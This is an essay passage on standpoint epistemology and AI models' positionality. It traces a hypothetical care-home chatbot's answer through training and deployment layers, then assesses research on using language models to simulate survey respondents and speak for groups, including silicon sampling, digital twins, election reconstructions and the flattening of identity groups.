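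### Haraway and Harding on hidden positions

In *Situated Knowledges*, the historian of science Donna Haraway (1988) rejects the claim to see "everything from nowhere", which she calls a god trick. Her argument starts with vision. A dog's eye, an insect's compound eye and a spy satellite each organize what they receive in their own way. No equipment gives an unprocessed picture, so an observer with better instruments still has a location.

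Haraway concludes that only a partial perspective can be objective, because it has a location that other people can find and question, so they can hold its author to account. She also rejects the relativist view that all perspectives are equally good, describing relativism as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She warns against romanticizing the views of less powerful people, which need critical examination too.

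In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) explains how careful people can overlook their own position. In her account, scientists repeat each other's experiments. If one researcher's values have distorted a result, a researcher with different values will probably get a different result, which will expose the distortion. But if they all share an assumption, their results will all agree, and nothing in the method will reveal the problem.

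Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to examine themselves and their community as critically as they examine their subject. She wants them to start with questions that arise from the lives of marginalized people. In one of her examples, taken from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do most of the work of looking after other people's bodies, including those of the old and the sick. This frees men for abstract work, and those men tend not to see the care as work. The invented survey asks whether "grown children" should take in their parents. Someone who started from the lives of women in North and South would also ask which of the children will do the lifting and washing.

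Harding accepts that conflicting claims can't both be true, so this isn't relativism. She argues that some lives are better places to find questions, not that the people who live them already have the answers. In *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) adds that neutrality can be an obstacle to objectivity when distorting interests have shaped a project from the start. For example, if a survey leaves out the division of work, counting its answers impartially won't correct the omission.

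Her argument applies to the common practice of comparing models with one another. In the polling tests described earlier, the two best models usually made their large errors in the same direction, and only comparison with real poll results revealed them. There is no such record for checking advice about a frail mother, so an assumption shared by every model could easily be mistaken for neutrality.

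### What a standpoint requires

Harding belongs to a school called standpoint theory. Fazelpour and Fleisher summarize it in three theses:

- Situated knowledge: what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
- Achievement: a standpoint is a set of concepts and abilities that people gain by working together to understand and resist oppression.
- Epistemic advantage: someone with a marginalized group's standpoint often has better access to knowledge about certain subjects.

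The philosopher Briana Toole states the first thesis more precisely. In her version, whether someone is in a position to know certain propositions depends on "some nonepistemic social facts about that agent", such as their place in a social hierarchy. A woman who has cared for her father for ten years may be in a position to know things about care that her brother is not.

Something similar is true of a model. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a study of C4, a large collection of web text. Filters meant to remove harmful content from C4 also removed African American English and text about LGBTQ people, so a model trained only on C4 would have less information about those people's lives. But the social facts here concern the people who wrote and filtered the text. The model has no income, age or family, and if it has no beliefs, it can't know anything in the ordinary sense. It satisfies the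 thesis only if facts about its makers and sources count as facts about the model.

The achievement thesis is harder to satisfy. Fazelpour and Fleisher explain that outsiders can meet it, but only by reflecting critically on the group's circumstances and taking part in inquiry with its members. A model can learn to predict what carers write without taking part in inquiry with them. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, adds that a critical standpoint interprets marginalized people's beliefs in light of the ideology that distorts them, rather than simply accepting those beliefs. If many carers believe that a good daughter never complains, a model trained on their survey answers will learn that belief, but that training won't teach it to criticize the belief. Carers could use a model to organize their discussions, but any resulting standpoint would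 belong to them, not to the model.

A model might still gain some of the epistemic advantage by learning concepts that marginalized groups have developed. For example, a model that has learned the concept of "microaggression" from their writing could recognize a case that someone unfamiliar with the concept would miss. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's judgments of new cases with those of people who have the relevant standpoint. A model that agreed closely with them would be useful in the way a well-read outsider is, but it would still depend on the group for new concepts and for corrections to old ones.

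### The view from everywhere

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that having no social position could be a strength. It starts from John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil hides their class, race, gender, talents and religion, so nobody can choose principles that favor their own group.

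People can't forget who they are. A rich person reasoning behind Rawls's veil of ignorance still has a lifetime of experience as a rich person. A language model has no wealth to forget, and it has learned from the arguments of both rich and poor people. Neuman therefore proposes that a model might approach impartiality by accumulating representations of many identities, rather than by hiding identities as Rawls does. Neuman calls the result a view from everywhere.

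He offers this as a hypothesis. In his abstract, he announces data comparing how people, base models and post-trained models judge classic moral dilemmas, but the paper, labeled Draft 2.0, contains no results. It describes the experiments that would test the hypothesis, so for now he supports it only with argument.

The argument has a gap, because a model with no identity of its own could still favor some people's views. Neuman himself lists four possible explanations for answers that seem impartial:

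| Explanation | What the model does | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Rawlsian reasoning | Protects basic liberties and the worst-off group, whoever they are | Its choice stays the same when the groups' names change |
| Averaging the corpus | Produces a compromise among the views in its training text | Its answers follow the frequency of views in the text |
| Dominant discourse | Repeats the norms of educated, English-speaking professionals | Its answers match those norms even where other people disagree |
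| Effects of post-training | Uses the language of fairness that its training rewarded | The pattern appears or grows after post-training |

Averaging wouldn't make a model impartial. Suppose 70% of people in North and 20% in South say yes to taking in parents. The two populations are equal, so 45% of people overall say yes. If people in North wrote four-fifths of the text about elder care, a model that averaged the text would get 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. Neuman points out that real training is less tidy, because repetition, the quality of a document and the coherence of an argument all affect how much the model learns from a text. Even if the text were weighted perfectly by population, the model would only learn the average opinion, which could be unfair to the daughters who do the caring.

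The findings in earlier sections fit the last two explanations better than a view from everywhere. Models' replies leaned heavily towards secular and self-expressive values, and an even mix of human outlooks shouldn't lean so consistently to one side. In Llama 2, much of the apparent balance on controversial questions appeared with post-training. None of these studies tested whether a model reasons justly, so they don't rule out the Rawlsian explanation.

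Neuman's proposed tests would address it more directly. One uses made-up groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, to avoid the associations of familiar names. Suppose a society has 45 Orins, 45 Belans and 10 Taves, and a model has to choose between two policies:

| | Each Orin | Each Belan | Each Tave | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60 | 60 | 10 | 55 |
| Policy B | 50 | 50 | 30 | 48 |

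The numbers measure well-being. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the 100 people, and wanted the highest expected well-being, would choose A. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to argue for utilitarianism. Someone who gave priority to the worst-off group, as Rawls does, would choose B. So hiding identities doesn't settle which policy is just, and accumulating them wouldn't either. A model that chose B but switched to A when the Taves were given the name of a real group, with every number unchanged, would be responding to the name.

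Neuman also wants researchers to compare a model's answers when it has no assigned identity, when it has one (such as employer or worker), and when it is told it doesn't know which position it will occupy. Running these comparisons on base and post-trained versions would help show where any impartiality comes from.

Haraway raises a deeper objection by denying that anyone can occupy every position at once and rejecting wholes made by adding up parts. Nagel's account points to the same difficulty, since a person who grasps all perspectives must include their own among them. A model that describes the views of North and South and then gives a balanced verdict leaves out the position from which it balanced them. More training text wouldn't supply that position, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give each view. Neuman accepts that such weighting is "itself an act of political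 philosophy" and limits models to an advisory role.

He also thinks a model's apparent impartiality may depend on its having nothing at stake. An agent with a long-term objective in an organization could become another interested party. If a care-home company deployed an agent to fill its rooms, the agent's lack of a childhood or a social class wouldn't make its advice disinterested.

### A position in layers

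Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a model's replies reflect a particular standpoint, even if its training text covers most of human culture. Particular people selected and filtered the text, rated the replies and wrote the instructions. In the paper's view, a model seems to speak from everywhere only because people have forgotten where its standpoint came from.

They prefer to talk about positionality instead of bias, because bias is always a deviation from some standard. The law may supply a standard for decisions about loans, but nobody has agreed on one for a poem or for advice about a parent. This argument seems right for open-ended answers but is less convincing when a model is supposed to match a named population, since the population's real answers provide a standard.

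In their account, a position is a place from which someone sees and speaks, and nobody can say anything without one. It is relative to a subject and an audience, and it develops through dialogue. Its owner can state it, and doing so exposes them to challenge. A model's answers fit the first part of this description reasonably well, but the model can't own a position or face any consequences for being wrong.

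The claim that every answer comes from somewhere is informative only if we specify where. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model's position as building up in layers: the training text, post-training, the system prompt (the deploying company's standing instructions), the application and the conversation itself. At each layer, they distinguish its makers' position, the behavior they intended and the behavior that resulted. The last two can differ, as they did with C4, whose makers intended to remove harmful text but also removed text in a dialect.

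### One answer traced through the layers

Suppose a company that advertises care homes runs a chatbot on its website. The daughter writes that she is exhausted and asks whether she should take her mother in. The chatbot replies:

> It's natural to feel torn. Many families find that a good care home lets them enjoy their time together again. You could ask a social worker for an assessment and visit a few homes nearby, such as Elm House. Whatever you decide, remember to look after yourself.

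Each layer may have contributed something:

| Layer | Possible contribution | Who could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | A social worker is the obvious person to ask | The people who collected and filtered the text |
| Post-training | The sympathetic opening and the advice to look after herself | The raters and the authors of their guidelines |
| System prompt | A care home is the first option | The website's product team |
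| Application | Elm House, from a list of homes that pay for a place | The website's owners |
| Conversation | The emphasis on relief, after she mentioned exhaustion | The daughter, for what she wrote |

Readers can't confirm any of this from the reply alone. Many families recommend care homes, so that sentence might have come from the training text. The company could find out by removing one layer at a time and asking the question again.

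Suppose the chatbot recommends a care home in 80% of its replies. The figure falls to 20% without the system prompt, 30% without the list of homes, and 10% without either. Removing the prompt lowers it by 60 points and removing the list lowers it by 50, but removing both lowers it by only 70. The two layers strengthen each other's effect, so nobody can divide the recommendation neatly between them. Murray-Rust and colleagues allow for this, and suggest that "inheritance" may describe the layers better than a stack does, because each layer has to work with what it receives from the one before.

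Sometimes an earlier layer persists despite a later one, as when a model keeps its usual position under a persona that a user has requested. At other times the later layers dominate. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a study in which the framing of the prompt explained about 90% of the variation in answers to the Political Compass Test. It therefore makes more sense to ask what position a particular product takes in a particular conversation than what position "the model" takes. On a carers' charity's website, for example, the same network might begin by asking the daughter whether her brothers could help.

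### Who answers for the position

The main objection is that a position needs someone answerable for it. Haraway, who writes that positioning implies responsibility, valued location because it lets people hold a speaker responsible. A model is trained on writing about care but has never given or received any, and the daughter can't hold it to account for bad advice. If nobody is answerable for the text, calling it a position may make it seem to deserve more respect than it does.

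Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that models are not accountable speakers, but reply that people treat a model's text as if someone were speaking and often believe it more than they should. Describing where the text comes from can correct this without implying that the model is a person. Accountability then belongs to the whole system of companies, workers, software and users.

This reply justifies positionality as a way of describing answers. It is weaker on accountability, because when a whole arrangement is responsible, it is easy for nobody to be held responsible. The company might attribute Elm House's inclusion to "the model's position", when its own staff had sold Elm House a place on the list. The description helps the daughter only if it identifies, for each part of the answer, someone who could have acted differently. Saying she was tired doesn't make her responsible for the recommendation.

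Murray-Rust and colleagues also consider the objection that it may be unethical to apply these ideas to corporate products, because feminist scholars developed them to explain why people believe marginalized speakers too little. They answer that the same ideas can explain why people believe some sources too much. That seems a fair use, as long as nobody concludes that a chatbot has a standpoint comparable to a carer's.

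### A useful positionality statement

Social scientists sometimes publish positionality statements, in which they explain their relationship to their subject and the people they study. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a proposal by Conti and Seele for an AI version, in which programmers would state their assumptions and political biases so users could learn what the system may have inherited. But knowing a programmer's politics would do little to help the daughter understand why the chatbot mentioned Elm House.

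"This model may reflect biases in its training data" would tell her even less, because it is true of every model. A good statement should contain claims that would be false of a different product. The website's might read:

> We built this assistant on a model trained mostly on English text, which includes little writing by people who care for a parent full-time. Most of the people who rated its replies were under 40. Care homes pay us to appear on our list, and we instruct the assistant to mention them. In 500 test conversations in March, it recommended a care home in 80% and asked who would provide the care in 12%. We have not tested it in other languages. Our head of advice, whose name and address are below, answers complaints and can change the instructions.

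This covers the makers, their intentions and the results, and it gives the daughter someone to complain to. It also discloses the company's financial interest, and she needs to know about the payments more than the raters' ages. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that statements about the people behind a model tend to cover those in weaker positions, such as annotators, while companies describe themselves abstractly.

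The statement needs a date and a version number, because a company can change a system prompt overnight. Most companies keep these prompts secret. A company that won't publish the full text could still disclose every instruction that favors its own interests, and let an outside auditor check that it left none out.

Harding's argument suggests a further requirement, since the company's staff can't be relied on to notice assumptions they all share. The company could give the 500 test conversations to people who care for their parents, ask them what the assistant never mentions, and print their reply unedited beside its own account.

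## Using a model to speak for a group of people

Carers who write their own reply to a company's account speak for themselves. A city council deciding how much to spend on home nurses might instead have a model put the case for everyone in South, because that is quicker. If the council then treats the model's text as South's position, it is making a much stronger claim than that the text describes South accurately.

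### Five ways to stand for other people

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing as making someone "present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Political Representation* describes the relations she distinguished. The last two columns apply those relations to South.

| Relation | What it requires | Could a model meet it? | Could the council? |
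|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling people | Shared views, interests or experiences | Partly in views, not in experiences | Yes, if its members come from South |
| Symbolizing them | They accept it as standing for them | Yes, as a flag can | Yes |
| Authorization | A recognized process gives it the position | Only if people in South choose to use it | Yes, through an election |
| Accountability | They can punish it or demand reasons | It can produce reasons but has nothing to lose | Yes |
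| Acting in their interest | Its actions serve them | Perhaps, in a narrow task | Yes |

It is hard to hold a model accountable. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes punishing a representative from having her explain what she did and why. A model can generate an explanation, but it may not match the process that produced the model's answer. Mansbridge also thinks explanation can largely replace punishment only when the representative already has her own reasons to want what the group wants, and nobody has shown that a model does. The institution that runs the model can at least be punished through the loss of money, a lawsuit or an election.

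An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes an old dispute over whether someone acting in people's interest should be a delegate, who follows her constituents' stated preferences, or a trustee, who uses her own judgment about what is best. Suppose the committee offers South a day center that no survey has asked about. A model meant to act as a delegate has no recorded preference to follow, so it has to guess, and in effect it acts as a trustee without having been appointed as one.

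A model avoids some of these problems if it claims only to represent a discourse, meaning a shared set of concepts and assumptions. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer propose that some actors represent discourses rather than people. For example, a model could present the argument that care is a debt to one's parents without saying how many people in South accept it. Ruth could still object to the wording, but the model wouldn't be implying that she agrees.

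Another danger is that a model's account of South could shape opinion there. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that if politicians shape voters' preferences, those preferences can't serve as an independent test of what the politicians do. Similarly, if newspapers quoted the model's account every week, a later survey might agree with it because the coverage had influenced the people surveyed.

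### From silicon samples to digital twins

Researchers have mostly studied a narrower task, in which a model fills in a questionnaire in place of a real person. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short biographies based on participants in a long-running American election survey. According to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026), Argyle's team called this "silicon sampling" and argued that the model had "algorithmic fidelity". A model has this property if characteristics and opinions go together in its simulated answers as they do in real ones. For example, if churchgoers in the survey tend to vote Republican, simulated churchgoers should too.

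Later work weakened the claim. Neruda and colleagues cite a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated averages could match real ones, but nearly half of the estimated relationships between variables differed significantly from those in human data.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a model far more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated everything but the interview two weeks later. In the current version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 answers in each person's place. These are its results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, with the tested questions removed from its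 information:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

In a well-known earlier result from this project, the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates adults judging Canada's national AI strategy, cites this result. The scale is flattering because, on the current figures, even giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that crude guess and people's own consistency a simulation closes. With the interview and survey answers, it closes (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about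 two-thirds of the gap. With demographic facts alone, it closes about 5%.

A simulation based on demographic facts captures little that is specific to the person. In a check on 200 participants, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time. A simulation based on interview and survey answers matched the person more often (73%) than it matched the simulation with no personal information (64%).

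The fuller information reduced other errors but didn't eliminate them. The spread of the model's answers was 70% of the real spread with demographic facts and 87% with the fuller information. The model exaggerated the effects of the experiments by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic facts and 4.9 with the fuller information. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who planned a study around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about 1/24 of the people needed. In the games, the extra information didn't help, and no version predicted people's choices better than using the average choice for everyone.

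Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### Tests on elections and polls

Neruda and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. They gave four OpenAI models ten facts, such as age, district and interest in politics, about each of 3,880 survey respondents. The models then estimated each person's chance of voting and of choosing each party. A respondent with an 80% chance of voting and a 50% chance of then choosing a party added 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 votes to that party's total. The best models' vote shares were off by an average of about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as close as good pre-election polls. But the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, estimated a zero chance of voting for 61% of the respondents.

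The models' training data included text from after the election. When asked directly for the result, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 0.5 points, so using the 3,880 profiles made the national estimate worse. Neruda and colleagues reply that the profiles add structure. For example, in GPT-4o's simulated votes, support for two allied coalitions rose and fell together, as it did in real local results. GPT-4o could also have learned this pattern from commentary on the same election. A vote held after the models' training would be a fairer test.

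*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) tested two small open models on 42 questions from a survey of 30 European countries. When the profiles gave only age, birth year and gender, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages across the questions was −0.03, or essentially none. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding up to 16 more facts brought no consistent improvement. Within a country, the models could hardly distinguish one person's answers from another's. Averaging neighboring countries' real results, which requires no model, came closer to each country's actual level of opinion than the models did.

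The Pew Research Center found similar faults in the United States. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins (simulations of particular people) estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. A companion piece, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

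Good results on famous questions can hide such failures. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their report comes from the survey company Verasight, which has an interest in this conclusion, but the finding fits the Czech result. It matters because a council usually wants a simulation for questions that nobody has polled.

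### Outsiders' versions of a group

Matching survey percentages also doesn't show whether a model has learned how a group's members see themselves or how outsiders see them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) studied this with 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models from 2023. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others wrote what they imagined a member of another group would say. The models answered each question 100 times in the role of each identity. The researchers measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' own words or to the outsiders' imitations.

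For the question of what it is like to belong to a group in America, the researchers made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures on each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. One model, answering as someone with impaired vision, began its opinion on immigration by saying it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether messages were offensive.

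Wang and colleagues attribute this to how people write online. Writers rarely state their own identity, and a text that mentions a blind person may well come from someone who can see. White people seldom mention being White, so more of the text that describes them as White comes from other people.

The models' answers also varied less than people's for almost every group. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three of them. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting made its text incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's.

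Wang and colleagues blame flattening on a training objective that rewards likely text, and expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way. This explanation seems too strong, because a model does best on that objective when its probabilities match the real frequencies, which is why training on poll percentages worked as well as it did. Post-training is a more likely cause. Their explanation for why models imitate outsiders is more convincing, because a model can't learn an author's identity from text that doesn't record it, however closely it matches that text. Pew's results suggest that a user in 2026 still has to check for both problems.

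Such errors matter more for some groups than for others. Wang and colleagues point out that carers and relatives have often spoken for autistic people and asked for medical treatment, while autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. A model that repeated the carers' and relatives' views in the voice of an autistic person could make this problem worse.

### Objections that accuracy can't answer

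In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had 19 qualitative researchers repeat an interview from one of their recent projects, with a model as the participant. At first, many of the model's stories sounded surprisingly like those the researchers had heard from people. After several exchanges, the researchers noticed that the answers lacked depth and context, and they could not tell whose experience the model was drawing on.

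The researchers also objected that a simulation takes away participants' consent and agency. A real carer can refuse a question, withdraw her interview or say that the researchers are asking about the wrong thing. A simulated carer can't do any of this on her behalf, and the people whose writing trained the model never agreed to take part. The researchers feared that communities would lose their say as a result. Their objection about consent doesn't depend on the quality of the simulation, but their judgments of quality are weaker evidence than a blind comparison would be, because they knew which interview was simulated and have a professional stake in interviewing people.

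*Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) identifies six fallacies in the case for replacing participants with models. Two of its arguments are especially strong, and the first is that matching answers don't show matching causes. A model and the people of South might both answer "no" more often when the mother has dementia, but the model could be repeating a common phrase about trained staff while the people are thinking of their own exhausted sisters. An experiment on the model would then mislead the council about what might change people's minds.

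The second is that only human data can show whether a simulated result is right. This could make simulation pointless, since anyone who has the human data can use that instead. Lin concludes that models should supplement participants rather than replace them.

Lin's claim that models lack minds and communicative intentions matters less here, because a model can make useful forecasts without a mind, as weather models do.

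Even if a model could predict every vote in South, the council would have no right to cancel the election, because a vote is a decision as well as a piece of information. Wang and colleagues quote a warning that as prediction becomes easier, letting people decide for themselves will seem increasingly burdensome.

### The case for simulation

Many defenders of simulated respondents can accept most of this because they propose a less ambitious use. Storybench's *AI Can Fake the Crowd* describes a review of about 30 studies. The review concluded that models can help researchers draft survey questions and run pilot tests but can't replace respondents. If a simulated farmer misreads a question, it does no harm for the pollster to check the wording.

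Another argument for simulation is that it could include people who are hard to reach, or spare participants from distressing material. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may sometimes be justified when a study would otherwise cost too much or harm the people in it. But the argument is weakest for hard-to-reach groups, because if few of their members answer surveys or write online, a model has less to learn from and researchers have less to check it against.

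The best reply to Lin's second argument is to use both kinds of data. Suppose the council has profiles of 10,000 people in South and interviews 200 of them, chosen at random. A model predicts that 70% of the 10,000 would say no. It predicts 66% for the 200, but only 57% of them say no. The model is 9 points too high for the 200, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 70 − 9 = 61%. The interviews remove the model's average error, and its predictions adjust for the 200 being a little less likely than most to say no.

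How much this helps depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With the best weighting, and far more profiles than interviews, n interviews are worth about

n / (1 − r²)

interviews, where r is the correlation between predicted and real answers. If r is 0.6, the 200 interviews are worth about 310. If r is 0.1, they are worth 202. So the negligible individual accuracy that Chuyao Wang found matters even to a council that wants only a total.

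*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model that starts from real data and predicts how far a group departs from the national figure. The model was trained on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. On new questions from familiar surveys, its error was 19% lower than the error from using the national figure alone, and 12% lower than that of a simple statistical model. When an earlier version was applied to an unfamiliar transport survey, a separate rule detected that the adjustments weren't helping and kept the known figure in 98% of cases. The rule needs some real answers from each new survey.

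Real data makes a large difference to what such a system predicts. Imam applied the model to a planned metro closure. A standard formula predicts that 9.3% of affected riders will change their behavior. The model predicted 11.8% when given that figure and 45% without it. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows which prediction is closest. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has not released the training data.

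### Whether public input supplies authority

Some AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. Anthropic later added a principle from this exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to judge how its models should respond, compared their views with its Model Spec and made some changes to the Spec.

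The participants in these exercises were advisers, because the companies chose them and the questions, and then decided which results to adopt. The exercises look a little like government by lottery, which some political theorists defend as a way to authorize representatives, but a lottery gives people authority only if a prior rule gives power to whoever is drawn. OpenAI gave its participants an account, in Mansbridge's sense, by publishing its changes, but they had no way to reject the account.

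Someone who votes that a chatbot should be honest hasn't asked it to argue her case on home nurses. Public input can make a company's rules more legitimate, especially if the company commits in advance to adopt the results or respond to them publicly, but only South can give permission to speak for South.

### Conditions for acceptable use

The main condition for using a model to speak for a group in drafting and pilot work is that real people test the final version. If the aim is just to collect varied reactions, the prompt has little reason to name a race, gender or disability. Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety from other prompts, such as ones that used randomly chosen invented characters.

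Anyone who uses a model to produce an estimate of opinion for publication should apply the same controls as in any test of fidelity and check the estimate against fresh human answers to similar questions. They should also call the figures estimates, since "65% of respondents" implies that people responded. The American Association for Public Opinion Research task force that published *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) developed a tool for disclosing uses of AI in surveys. Pew goes further, with a rule in Deane's *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026) that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys".

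For the model's text to count as South's position, people in South or an elected body should first vote to use the model for one subject and a fixed period. A named person from South should approve the text, answer the committee's questions and be removable from the role. The text should report the views of the 40% who don't say no, in words they have approved, and anyone in South should be able to read it and object before the hearing. Until those conditions are met, the council can read the text as a briefing but still has to invite people from South to speak.
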